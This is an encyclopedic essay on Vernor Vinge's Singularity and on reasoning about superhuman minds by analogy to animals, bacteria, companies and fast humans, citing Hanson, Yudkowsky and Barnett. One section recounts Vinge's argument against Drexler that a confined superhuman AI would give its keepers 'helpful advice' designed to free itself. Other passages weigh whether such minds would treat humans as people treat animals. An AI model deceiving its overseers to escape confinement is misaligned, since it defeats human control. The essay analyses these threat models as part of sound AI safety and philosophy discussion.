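# Reasoning about superhuman minds by analogy, in futurism and science fiction

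## What did Vinge mean by a superhuman mind, and why did he think writers could not describe one?

A superhuman mind is one that clearly exceeds the best human thinking in general, whether it runs on a computer, in an altered human brain, or in a network or group. Forecasters reason about such minds when they ask what the world would be like with them in it, and science fiction writers have to do so whenever they put one in a story. Both work largely by comparison. They may say that a superhuman mind will treat us as we treat animals, behave like a very large company, or be like a person who thinks much faster. People still disagree about how far to trust these comparisons, and much of the argument goes back to Vernor Vinge.

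Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University for thirty years and won five Hugo Awards, science fiction's best-known prize. He held that if minds much greater than ours arrived, we would be unable to understand the world that followed. He nevertheless kept writing about such minds for the rest of his career.

### The Singularity

Vinge first used the word "singularity" in his sense on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference in 1982, and he gave the idea its full statement at a NASA symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, defined the Singularity as the creation by technology of entities with greater than human intelligence, and called it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He listed four routes to it: computers that become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent,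 large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that user and machine count as one superhuman thinker, and biological improvement of the human intellect. (In a later interview with Richard Marshall he added a fifth, in which the microprocessors embedded in everyday objects jointly become a superhuman being.)

Vinge took the idea of an "intelligence explosion" from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could build an even better one. Good expected such a machine to be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Vinge thought Good had not pursued the disturbing consequence, which was that the machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

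Vinge used "Singularity" more narrowly than people do now, when it can mean almost any acceleration of technology. For him, superhuman intelligence was essential. Without it, he wrote, there would be a glut of technical riches that nobody ever properly absorbed. He knew that the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in the 1950s, but he took von Neumann to mean ordinary progress going ever faster.

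In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, Vinge spoke of superhuman beings as smarter than humans in every way that we think of humans as smart and creative. A machine that beats everyone at only one thing does not meet that standard. He told Marshall that Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, fell clearly short of humans' general abilities.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

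Vinge drew his most useful distinction while arguing about whether superhuman machines could be confined. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed that people could confine such machines and safely use what they produced. In reply, Vinge asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of your own time, he wrote, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free.

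Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind equivalent to a human one that runs much faster. If the prisoner thinks a million times faster than the masters, a year of the prisoner's thought takes about 32 seconds on the masters' clock. Vinge guessed that such a prisoner would "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks outside would be more than 57,000 years for the prisoner.

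By strong superhumanity, Vinge meant something more than a human mind running faster. He admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be, and gave an example instead. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life, and he plainly expected the answer to be no. He allowed that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. So the dog is limited by the way its mind is organised, which extra speed doesn't change.

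In an email discussion with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge applied the same test to uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. An upload that merely ran faster would be only weakly superhuman, he wrote, because the person "would not become much greater within themselves". Even an immortal upload could go no further than the original blueprint allowed. Outsiders would still see a form of superhumanity, because the upload would produce answers faster than any ordinary person could. Weak and strong superhumanity may therefore look alike from outside, at least for a while.

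The dog example makes it plausible that some minds have limits that no amount of time will overcome, but it doesn't show whether the human mind is one of them. Some of the people who debated Vinge in 1998 thought that it was not. The aside about rewiring also applies differently to dogs and humans. The fast dog needs somebody else to rewire it, while a fast human with 57,000 years to spare might work out how to do it alone. Weak superhumanity could then turn into the strong kind without outside help. Vinge did not make this point about the prisoner, but it fits his general expectation that superhuman minds would create still more intelligent ones.

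Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence mistakenly relied on the weak model. The best guesses about the world after the Singularity, he wrote, would come from thinking about the nature of strong superhumanity. Novelists would find this advice hard to follow, because they can write only the weak kind.

### The opaque wall

Writers of hard science fiction try to stay consistent with known science and to work out in detail what technology might do. Vinge suggested that they were perhaps the first people to feel the Singularity as a practical problem. The more carefully they extrapolated, the more they felt "an opaque wall across the future". Earlier writers could set their godlike beings millions of years ahead and write about people in the time before then, but Vinge's generation expected such beings soon. (He said in 1993 that he would be surprised if the Singularity came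 before 2005 or after 2030.) He wrote that only galactic empires might once have seemed to belong to a post-human age, but now even interplanetary ones did.

There is a little outside evidence for the wall. *Reason*'s *Superhuman Imagination*, an article built around an interview with Vinge, contrasted the epics of Isaac Asimov and Frank Herbert, set thousands of years ahead among people much like us, with a newer generation in which many of the top writers would not speculate more than 20 years ahead. This is a journalist's impression, not a count of books. The explanation the article reported was that technology in general was accelerating, which made the old far futures look parochial. That is broader than Vinge's explanation, and a writer could accept it without believing in superhuman minds.

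New inventions have always had consequences that nobody expected, but people could understand them once they had happened. In *Vernor Vinge*, a podcast interview printed in the science fiction magazine Lightspeed, Vinge said that Mark Twain, brought forward to the present, would need a day or two to catch up, whereas nobody could explain our world to a goldfish. After the Singularity, we would be in the goldfish's position. A forecaster who accepts this can at least respectably say that their model stops working in a certain year and predict nothing beyond it.

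The wall is a practical problem for novelists, because they have to write something. Writers often describe things beyond their own abilities. An author who cannot run can write about a champion sprinter by simply asserting the sprinter's speed, and can do the same with a starship whose engine nobody knows how to build. Cleverness is harder to assert. A reader who is told that a character is the greatest strategist alive will want to see a strategy, and the author has to think of it first.

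An author can get around this problem with a weakly superhuman character, whose only advantage is speed, by spending a month on a reply that the character gives in a second. Extra time doesn't help with a strongly superhuman character. If the dog example carries over to us, the author could work for a thousand years and still not produce the character's thought. Vinge also pointed out to Blaschke that neither he nor his present-day audience was post-human, so even an author who had the right thoughts would have no readers who could understand them.

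### Campbell's refusal

Vinge met the problem in 1962, as a high school senior, when he set out to write a story about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. The plot, he recalled in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, included preliminary experiments on a chimpanzee. He described it to his younger sister, who told him that it sounded pretty dull apart from the chimpanzee. He saw that she had a point, and that the chimpanzee story had an obvious ending. So he wrote that one, "Bookworm, Run!", and meant to follow it with "the important story, the one with a human hero". John W. Campbell, the influential editor of the magazine *Analog*, also liked the chimpanzee and bought the story, which appeared in 1966.

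Even the chimpanzee differed from the many cyborgs *Analog*'s readers already knew. According to *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024), earlier writers had used machinery to make characters physically stronger or to unsettle their sense of identity. Vinge wanted to imagine what it would be like to think better. He later said of the attempt that he had tried a straightforward extrapolation of technology and "found [himself] precipitated over an abyss". He said writers face the same problem whenever they consider creating intelligences greater than their own.

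Vinge proposed to Campbell a story about a human with amplified intelligence, and Campbell is supposed to have written back: "Sorry — you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The wording comes from the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit group concerned with technological risks, which attributes it to Vinge's own account in his story collection. Since this is Vinge's memory of a letter, repeated by others, the exact words may be wrong, but there is no particular reason to doubt the gist.

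Campbell's first claim, that Vinge could not write the story, is an ordinary judgment for an editor to make about a beginner. His second, that nobody else could either, is much stronger than he needed to turn down a proposal. It must mean that the difficulty lies in the subject, so a better writer would fail too. Campbell gave no argument for this, at least in his surviving words. Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superhumanity, published some three decades after he began "Bookworm, Run!", can serve as one. By that distinction, an author can portray a human who merely thinks faster or remembers everything, but not one who has become a different kind of thinker.

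### Unknowable, and described anyway

Vinge's unknowability claim varied in strength. He told Blaschke that the world after the Singularity was "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side" of it. In the 1998 exchange with Finney and colleagues, he made the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. The milder version lets writers describe superhuman minds, though poorly, while the strong version rules out describing them at all. By 2008 Vinge was leaning towards the strong version again. In an interview from that year, which Orban published after Vinge's death in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), he said he was more inclined than most people to think we cannot see beyond the event horizon, the boundary of a black hole from which no light escapes.

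Vinge claimed only that the post-human world would be unintelligible to people as they are now, and people might change. He liked to tell how the roboticist Hans Moravec had agreed with everything he said at the 1982 conference except the word "singularity". Moravec said the change would look smooth and perfectly clear to anybody whose own intelligence was rising along with the machines', and he intended "to ride that curve". Vinge granted the point, but it doesn't help writers in the present, whose intelligence has not risen in this way.

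In the 1993 paper Vinge asked what would happen a month or two after the Singularity, or a day or two, and wrote, "I have only analogies to point to". His analogy was the rise of humankind. On the strong version of his claim he should have stopped there, but he went on for pages. He proposed that a strongly superhuman intelligence would contain many smaller minds as components, some of them roughly human in ability, and that some of these would have a single-minded dedication to their work that we would treat as a mental illness. He also discussed what would become of the self and which ideas of ethics might survive. He told Finney and colleagues, with a smiley, that he liked to speculate about the post-human world, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so.

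His metaphor leaves some room for this. In the podcast interview that Lightspeed printed, he said he thought of the word "singularity" because of black holes, from which, in general relativity, one can get only a few types of information. Physicists outside a black hole can learn its mass, electric charge and spin, but nothing about what fell in. If superhuman minds are like that, an outsider might be able to learn some of their broad properties but not their thoughts. Vinge did not take the comparison this far, but it would explain why he felt free to discuss some things about such minds and not others.

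Vinge speculated about superhuman minds in two ways. One was by human-like analogy, which means inferring something about a superhuman mind from its supposed likeness to a person or to a relation that people know, such as the relation between humans and other animals. In the interview with Orban, he used the phrase "reasoning by analogy" himself when he argued from how fast early humans changed the world of other animals to how fast something smarter than us might change ours. The other was to reason from system attributes, which are general properties of any information-processing system, such as its speed, bandwidth, delays, size or how easily it can copy itself. Here the reasoner asks what follows when one of these attributes takes a value that no human brain has. Neither label is Vinge's. He came closest to recommending the second method when he advised thinking about the nature of strong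 superhumanity, which he followed with remarks on bandwidth and on selves that copy and merge. He often used both methods at once, as in his example of the prisoner in the house. The million-to-one ratio is a system attribute, and it supports the claim that the prisoner would have time to find a way out. The claim that the prisoner would want to get out rests on a human-like analogy, which Vinge introduced with the words "Imagine yourself".

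## What do animals, people, bacteria and companies tell us about superhuman minds?

Vinge's human-like analogies have the same form as an argument Thomas Reid published in 1785. Reid noted that the other planets, like the earth, orbit the sun, take their light from it and turn on their axes, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" that living creatures inhabited them. Paul Bartha's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), discusses Reid's case and sets out the general form. A familiar thing, the source, resembles a less familiar thing, the target, in some known respects, and the source has a further property. The conclusion is that the target has that property too, or one like it. This can be false even when the premises are true, so the argument gives only some degree of support, and it is hard to say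 how much.

### When a likeness counts

Counting similarities isn't enough to show whether an analogy is sound. Bartha borrows an example about swans and lines. Two swans can have the same colour and two line segments the same length, and both relations obey the same logical rules. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of equal length do too.

The philosopher Mary Hesse used terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes to analyze analogies. The *positive analogy* consists of the known likenesses between source and target, and the *negative analogy* consists of the known differences. The *neutral analogy* consists of the properties of the source that the target may or may not share, and the conclusion is always about one of these. Hesse required that the known likenesses be causally connected to the inferred property in the source. She also rejected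 an analogy once the target was found to lack something essential to the source. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat by comparing heat to a flowing fluid, but heat can turn into other forms of energy, while no fluid disappears as it flows.

Bartha thinks Hesse's rules point in the right direction but exclude some good arguments, including most of those in mathematics. He replaces them with two conditions. First, the source must have a clear connection, which he calls "prior association", between the known similarities and the further property. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical disanalogy to break it. Which disanalogies are critical depends on the connection. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple life exists or once existed on Mars. This argument gives better support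 for life on the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago than on present-day Mars, even though present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely, because cold makes life harder.

Most of Reid's likenesses do badly on the first condition, because he gave no reason to think that moons have anything to do with life. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected the argument because people knew so little about the planets. The philosopher Susan Stebbing judged it less harshly, since Reid had claimed so little. Anybody reasoning about superhuman minds knows even less than Reid did about the planets. His planets at least existed and he could observe their moons, whereas even the "known" likenesses between a superhuman mind and anything else are suppositions. Vinge also had no experiment to propose, unlike Benjamin Franklin, who listed twelve ways in which lightning agreed with the electricity in his laboratory,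 inferred that metal points would attract lightning, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made."

Bartha also distinguishes analogies that make a conclusion probable to some degree from those that only show it deserves investigation. Vinge mostly needed the second kind. In his 1998 replies to critics, he said that he liked to think about the future in scenarios, and that his own scenarios were not consistent with one another.

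### Humans and the other animals

Vinge's main analogy in 1993 compared the arrival of superhuman minds with the arrival of humans among the animals. He reasoned that animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, which has to try out each solution in the world, while people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials even faster would make the future as different from our past as we are from the animals. In 1998, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the question of how steep the change would be, Vinge said he expected it to be steep "mostly by analogy with past progress".

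This is a better argument than Reid's because it includes a mechanism, trying things out in one's head. But that can't be the whole explanation for the rise of humankind. People with brains about as large as ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anybody planted a crop, and most of what humans have done to the world came later. People also pass on what they learn, and their population grew very large. A superhuman mind might start with everything humans have written down, in which case it could change the world faster than the comparison suggests. But a trial in the head can replace a trial in the world only where the thinker already knows how the world behaves. Elsewhere somebody has to do the experiment, and faster thinking doesn't speed up a chemical reaction or a growing plant. The rise of humankind is therefore much better evidence for a large change, faster than earlier ones,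 than for a transformation within the "day or two" that Vinge wondered about.

A second analogy concerns how humans would fare in a post-human era. Vinge (1996) observed in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?* that many people fear this era because they reason from how humans treat "the dumb animals". He agreed that they have much to fear if that reasoning holds.

Whether it does hold depends on why humans treat animals as they do. People kill cattle because they want to eat them, and a machine would have no such appetite. That difference is fatal to an argument that rests on appetite. But people also destroy animals from which they want nothing, by ploughing or building on the land where the animals live. Here the connection is that humans want the same land and don't care enough about its occupants to leave it alone. A superhuman mind could be in that position towards us without ever being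 hungry. A more serious disanalogy for this version is that chimpanzees did not design human beings, whereas people would design at least the first superhuman machines and could try to make them care. (They would have less say over any minds that those machines went on to design.)

The forecast also depends on which organism is used in the analogy. In the 1998 discussion, the physicist Michael Nielsen compared superhuman minds and humans with humans and bacteria, and Vinge liked the comparison. He agreed that humans have never dominated bacteria, and thought superhumans might likewise share a territory with us. They might even prefer to live somewhere else, such as the surface of a neutron star, where higher data rates would be possible. But he weakened this hopeful forecast by adding that second- and third-rate superhumans might remain stuck in our part of the universe. A bigger problem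 is that humans lack the advantages that have let bacteria hold out against us. Bacteria are innumerable, can double their numbers in less than an hour, and live almost everywhere, including inside us, where we need some of them.

### Bacteria that share genes

Vinge had already used bacteria differently, to stand for the superhuman minds themselves, in the 1996 essay he wrote for a British science fiction convention on the theme of evolution. He thought most people picture evolution as creatures succeeding at one another's expense, with the losers dying without offspring. Bacteria have been evolving in another way for far longer. They pass genes directly to one another across a very wide range of types, so losers as well as winners contribute to later solutions. He compared the whole bacterial kingdom to a library holding about four billion years of solutions, and pointed to the spread of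 antibiotic resistance as evidence of how well the library works.

He then asked readers to imagine a worldwide reasoning system with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. The nodes' boundaries and identities would keep shifting. Competition would become "more a sharing in which the losers continue to participate".

An analogy between a bacterium and a superhuman mind can hold even though they have hardly any features in common. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes how people match things by their roles in a shared set of relations. This analogy depends on whether exchange between rivals has the same effects in both cases. The table takes each of Vinge's comparisons separately. He mostly doesn't spell out the links and disanalogies in his essay.

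| Bacteria (source) | Superhuman minds (target) | Link | Disanalogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes pass directly between very different types. | Minds pass knowledge or working parts directly to one another. | Copying a solution costs less than finding it again. | Nearly all life uses the same genetic code, so a borrowed gene usually makes sense to its new owner. Two minds might store what they know in incompatible ways. |
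| The boundaries between "species" are nearly invisible. | The thresholds between self and others are low, and identities change. | Constant exchange wears away the differences that mark one party off from another. | A bacterium has no wish to remain itself. A mind might have one, and might refuse the exchange. |
| Losers' genes turn up in later solutions. | Losers continue to take part. | A useful solution keeps its value after its owner has lost. | A gene can outlive the bacterium that carried it. |
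| Old types survive in niches, such as places without oxygen. | Smaller minds, perhaps of human size, do the work that needs mobility or has poor communications. | Different conditions favour different solutions. | Bacteria that need oxygen can't take over places without it. A superhuman mind might do well everywhere. |

The biology in the first row is sound, and hospitals deal with its consequences every day. Vinge overstated the claim in the third row when he called bacterial evolution a competition in which "little is ever lost". Bacteria readily shed genes they don't use, and unique genes can be lost when a type dies out. Vinge recommended Lynn Margulis's books for his view of bacteria. She was a distinguished biologist, but she was also well known for stressing cooperation in evolution.

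The greater problem is with Bartha's first condition. Vinge's forecast of a kinder world requires that sharing genes make competition among bacteria milder, and it doesn't. He said himself that bacteria compete with and consume one another. Sharing helps a solution survive, but the bacterium that found it may still die. So the bacteria support the forecast that little knowledge would be lost in a world of superhuman minds. They support the forecast that competition there would not be "for life and death" only if a mind is nothing more than what it knows. Vinge may have been willing to accept something close to that. He wrote that such a world would undermine the notion of a persistent self, and that it was frightening for this reason. A reader who doesn't accept it can draw a much bleaker forecast from the same bacteria, in which knowledge survives and the minds that discovered it die.

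### Two opposite forecasts

People who reason from our treatment of animals expect the post-human world to be terrible for us. Vinge reasoned from bacteria and concluded that it "need not be a cruel world". He called the bacterial and corporate models much more appropriate for the post-human era, but gave little reason for this beyond the low thresholds between selves.

The forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because the animal analogy is about how the strong treat the weak, while the bacterial one is about how superhuman minds would treat each other. Both could be right, just as human scientists share their results freely with other scientists and also experiment on mice.

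They conflict only if humans would be among those doing the sharing. Vinge seems to have assumed so, since he described people as part of the worldwide computer network and as the most important feature in its success. A few sentences later he described a system with many superhuman nodes, but he didn't say what had become of the people. Whether humans would be included might depend on how superhuman minds arose. Some people would start out inside the system on the routes in his 1993 paper that involve human beings, while everybody would start outside if a laboratory built a superhuman machine by itself.

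Being inside at the start may not be enough. Other bacteria take up a gene because it is useful to them, so it matters whether people would still have something to offer that the other minds couldn't produce more easily themselves. We can partly check this before any superhuman mind exists, by seeing whether people's contribution keeps its value as machines improve in work the two already do together. It also matters what happens to contributors after others have copied their contribution, and the example of bacteria is not reassuring on that point. Vinge mentioned that free oxygen drove the strictly anaerobic bacteria from the open surface of the earth almost two billion years ago. The oxygen came from other bacteria. The anaerobes survive in mud and in the guts of animals, and a pessimist could reasonably take them, rather than the bacteria that share genes, as the model for us.

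### Companies as models, and as rivals

Bacteria don't vary much in size and have no hierarchy, so they are a poor model for minds that grow and divide. Vinge turned instead to companies, which range from tiny to immense, can have layers of command, and change size constantly. He wrote that their competition is mainly a matter of knowledge, and that very few participants die of it because what the losers knew can often continue elsewhere. He inferred that very large superhuman minds might form to work on an extremely complex problem, then break down into "smaller souls" when that became more efficient.

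The part about size is one of his better analogies. Since Ronald Coase's work in the 1930s, economists have explained the size of firms by comparing what it costs to coordinate people inside a firm with what it costs to deal with them outside. That explanation doesn't depend on the workers being human. The part about gentle competition is weaker. When a company fails, its employees take what they know to their next job. They survive because they have lives outside the company and laws to protect them. A superhuman mind that lost a competition would have no such protection unless something similar to law provided it.

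Vinge offered companies as a model and said that calling them living creatures was, for the present, "a whimsy or a legal contrivance". Others think that superhuman agents already exist and that companies are among them. In a 2002 interview with Alex von Thorn, Vinge praised Gregory Stock's book *Metaman* (1993), which he described as saying that people and their technology together already have superhuman capability. He regarded this as one path to the Singularity, which would come when the combination got good enough at producing new ideas to count as a "creativity machine". Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought the risk from a Singularity very small, but argued that we already share the world with artificial intelligent agents, namely corporations.

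Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, went further in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) and put the Singularity itself in the past. He identified it with the industrial revolution and said it was over by the close of 1918, a view he called a "semi-crank pet notion". Technology had grown in ways that defeated even geniuses' long-term forecasts, he argued, and human life had changed beyond recognition. In a passage that The New Atlantis reprinted, he added that the period had created "vast, inhuman distributed systems" of information-processing and control, including the self-regulating market. Vinge would not have thought the first two points enough, since for him there was no Singularity without superhuman intelligence. Shalizi's case against him therefore depends on the third point, and on whether a market or a bureaucracy counts as a mind.

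The science fiction writer Charles Stross gave the idea a popular form in *Dude you broke the Future*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017. According to Boing Boing (2017), he called companies "slow AIs", machines that people have built to pursue one kind of growth ahead of any moral consideration. He suggested that technology billionaires who dread runaway AI are projecting onto computers their fears of the businesses they only nominally command. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* concluded from the talk that the history of companies should be our template for thinking about machine minds.

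Ted Chiang, also a science fiction writer, made a different point in the same month, though people often treat the two as one. A discussion thread called *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017) quotes the central passage of his essay. Chiang wrote that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it could take almost any form, including a benevolent genie or a mathematician who does nothing but prove incomprehensible theorems, but that when Silicon Valley tries to imagine it, the result is "no-holds-barred capitalism". His claim is about where the idea of superintelligence comes from. It is a problem for Stross as well as for Silicon Valley, because if people modelled the imagined superintelligence on a company, it isn't a discovery that companies resemble it.

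The best argument for counting companies as superhuman agents is based on what they do. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, an essay that counts an organisation's computers as part of it, points out that economists routinely model organisations as having preferences, and that organisations have great power to get what they prefer. They also produce things that no individual could, such as the design of a modern airliner.

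Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on machine superintelligence and a frequent opponent of such comparisons, replies that a company can't have a thought that none of its members could have. He grants that companies far exceed individuals at work that can be divided among many people, such as designing an airliner, but says that some work can't be divided. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have played the board game Go only about as well as its best player, and would have lost to the world champion. When the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game against the rest of the world, he won. Companies also think no faster than the people in them, and outsiders can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following.

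The airliner complicates Yudkowsky's principle. No engineer understands the whole design, so in one sense the company has thought something that none of its members can. But someone at the company could understand each step, and a colleague could check it. A superhuman mind might take steps that no human could understand, which no company has done.

It doesn't follow that no group of people ever could, since a brain can think what no single neuron can. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* concludes that they are so only in a limited sense. It places companies closest to what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, a term he reserves for systems much more powerful than any present human group. A commenter on the article replied that people might one day be organised cleverly enough for their interaction to emulate a greater mind. That may be so, but present companies are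 poor evidence for it, because the people in them are too badly connected to work together as neurons do. *The UFAI among us*, an essay that regards companies as artificial intelligences built out of people, admits that they pass information down a hierarchy well but up it badly, and are even worse at adding up small correlations.

Stross and Yudkowsky can both be right because they infer different things from companies. Stross only needs companies to show that a system can pursue an aim that few of its members would choose. They do show this, since each employee has reasons to do a particular job and nobody has to endorse what the company does overall. Whether a company would lose at Go is irrelevant to this point. Yudkowsky's disanalogies become critical when someone uses companies to infer how clever a superhuman mind would be, or to conclude that it would be no more dangerous than a large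 firm. A firm's employees would refuse some orders, and its rivals, customers and government all think as fast as it does.

### A person with very good intuition

A large company may be run by someone of ordinary ability who makes decisions based on what thousands of others report. In 1998 Vinge suggested that a superhuman mind might be organised similarly, though he got the idea from human psychology. He was replying to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way. Vinge said he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong version of the unknowability claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible.

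People rely on unconscious abilities for much of their thinking, including creativity, and become aware only of the results. Vinge borrowed Marvin Minsky's account of the mind as a society of simpler agents, and imagined a being whose internal society was far more complicated than ours. The top agent, which makes the decisions, might be no deeper than a human being. But the whole being would be more creative and competent than any human, and to us it would seem like a person with extraordinarily good "intuition".

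Vinge called this situation "fairly imaginable", and it is convenient for a novelist, who can write the character's conscious thoughts as a human's and simply assert that the hunches are right. It is weaker as a forecast. People learn how far to trust their hunches because they can usually check them later, by slower reasoning or by seeing what happens. An agent of human depth might be unable to check recommendations that drew on vast amounts of information. It could then only accept them, so the decisions would really be made lower down, in the part that Vinge left undescribed, and we would understand only the part that speaks for the being. There is also no obvious reason for a designed mind to have a narrow conscious part on top of a large unconscious one. Human brains may have this arrangement because of how they evolved, and somebody building a mind from scratch could choose another.

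### Should analogy give way to theory?

All these analogies depend on the link between the known similarities and the conclusion, so one might drop the bacteria and the companies and argue directly from that link. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a November 2008 exchange on this question, which arose in an argument about whether a machine that improved itself could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson had brought up Doug Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team in the 1960s built tools to help them build better tools but did not come close to taking over anything. Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting".

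In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson argued that every comparison relies on an abstraction, which keeps some details and neglects the rest. Calculating how hard a hammer hits requires its length, the mass of its head and how much it recoils. To see that nobody should hold it up in a thunderstorm, it is enough to know that it is long and conducts electricity. Whether a likeness is deep or superficial therefore depends on the purpose. A hammer and a mask of similar colour and texture are alike for somebody decorating a wall, but not for somebody packing a bag. For Hanson, people resort to analogy when they lack a suitable abstraction and have to guess from whichever features usually seem interesting. He thought the economics of innovation and growth provided suitable abstractions, and that in those terms the coming of machine minds was relevantly similar to the arrival of humans, farming and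 industry.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, answered that we must ask where an abstraction comes from. We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people who drank it. We can also predict it without ever having seen a poisoning, if we know how coniine, a chemical in hemlock, disrupts the junction between nerve and muscle. Only the second method works for things with no precedent. Nobody could have predicted the beginning of life from its similarity to an earlier event, but the atoms behaved as atoms always had. Yudkowsky wrote that grouping human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under the word "singularity" very nearly settles the argument before it starts. Hanson replied that his grouping wasn't arbitrary, because economists had spent decades testing the ideas behind it on other systems whose capacity depended mainly on knowledge.

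In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, a reader called Aron objected that the hemlock example unfairly set a five-year-old's reasoning against a graduate's. He said that what mattered was how much you think you know about the underlying mechanics. This seems right for superhuman minds. Chemists know what the coniine in hemlock does. Since nobody knows what the parts of a strongly superhuman mind would be, a causal theory would have to start from properties that any such mind must have, whatever its parts.

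Vinge's analogy with bacteria shows the benefit of partial abstraction. His claim, stated abstractly, is that solutions tend to outlive their finders when copying a solution is easier than finding it. Biologists can test this on bacteria and economists on firms, and it gives some reason to expect the same of superhuman minds that could copy one another's work. Bacteria then become one supporting case among several. The abstract claim does not support the comforting conclusion, because it does not cover what happens to the finders.

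The argument about analogies resumed in January 2024, this time over comparisons used to discuss the dangers of AI. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Matthew Barnett (2024) collected examples of people likening AI to aliens, octopuses, engineered viruses, nuclear weapons and the Coca-Cola Corporation. He thought speakers chose such comparisons for the images they evoked, and that the comparisons gave the impression of a credible model of AI where none existed. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had repeated a comparison with raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which might be charming when young but tear your face off when grown. Barnett asked why she had not chosen a golden retriever. He said the chimpanzee showed that a carefully raised AI could conceivably turn on people, but gave no reason to think it likely. He wanted people to make detailed arguments about AI itself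 and use analogies only to explain and illustrate.

His complaint about selection applies to Vinge, who chose bacteria when somebody with different needs could have chosen parasites. Vinge was candid about his motives. In the 1996 essay he wrote that he found "some comfort" in bacteria as an alternative to the conflict and death among animals. Two years later he told the writer David Brin that he had probably taken up the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need.

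Barnett's critics doubted that he could do without analogies himself. He had described AIs as "born directly into our society" to fill human-shaped holes in it, and readers objected that this brought children to mind. He answered that he had labelled the passage as deliberately evocative, not as an argument. He had also called his expectations a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends". One reply objected that this extrapolation also lacked an explicit model, and so was "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". The objection has some force, since extending a trend assumes that the future will resemble the past in the relevant way. But a trend, unlike the chimpanzee analogy, has numbers that later events can contradict.

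Other critics refused to discuss whether AI is, on the whole, more like an alien or a dog. An analogy has to hold only for the point at issue. Physics textbooks, for example, compare electromagnetic fields with shaking strings, even though fields and strings differ in other ways. *Analysis of key AI analogies*, a later essay that discusses Barnett's criticism, presents seven analogies side by side, arguing that relying on only one leads to blind spots and overconfidence.

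Comparing rival analogies is most useful when it reveals the fact on which they differ, as it does with Barnett's golden retrievers and chimpanzees. Golden retrievers are safe because people bred dogs for tameness over thousands of generations, and nobody has done this with chimpanzees. Raising a young chimpanzee kindly changes only its upbringing. The choice between the two analogies therefore depends on how far the makers of a superhuman mind could shape its dispositions, as breeders do, rather than only bring up something whose dispositions they had not chosen.

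## What follows from a mind's speed, bandwidth and ability to copy itself?

A superhuman mind's signals could not travel faster than light, and its computing would give off some heat. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999), Anders Sandberg, who had taken part in the 1998 exchange with Vinge, started from the premise that physics constrains intelligent beings regardless of their motives, culture or technology. He used it to work out what planet-sized minds could and couldn't do. This is reasoning from system attributes, so in principle it doesn't matter whether the system resembles a person or a bacterium.

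### Selves that copy, merge and change size

Vinge had reasoned like this in 1993, though with less physics, when he named the features he considered essential to strong superhumanity. Such beings would communicate at variable bandwidths (amounts of information carried per second), sometimes far higher than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge pieces of a self, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem it was working on.

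Human speech carries only about 35 to 40 bits a second, according to *Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on how the brain assembles words. The rate varies little between languages, because languages that pack more information into each syllable are spoken more slowly. Vinge guessed that a link into the optic nerve could carry about a million bits a second, at least 25,000 times as much as speech.

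This comparison overstates the link's advantage. The figure for speech measures information that a listener can use, while the million bits are raw capacity. Our eyes already send the brain a great deal of data, yet people reading silently take in words only somewhat faster than they could hear them. A wider channel helps only if the receiving mind can use what comes through it. Vinge saw that merely implanting a grid of receivers in a brain would not work, but he thought the grid might do more if it was present while the embryo's brain was forming.

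Minds that ran as software might not have this bottleneck. Hans Moravec estimated in *Pigs in Cyberspace* that less than 10^15 bits would encode the equivalent of a human brain. Copying that many bits would take about 800,000 years at the speed of speech, 32 years at Vinge's million bits a second, and 17 minutes at a trillion. People have to choose a tiny part of what they know and put it into words, but a software mind with a fast enough link might be able to transfer a whole skill more quickly than it could explain it.

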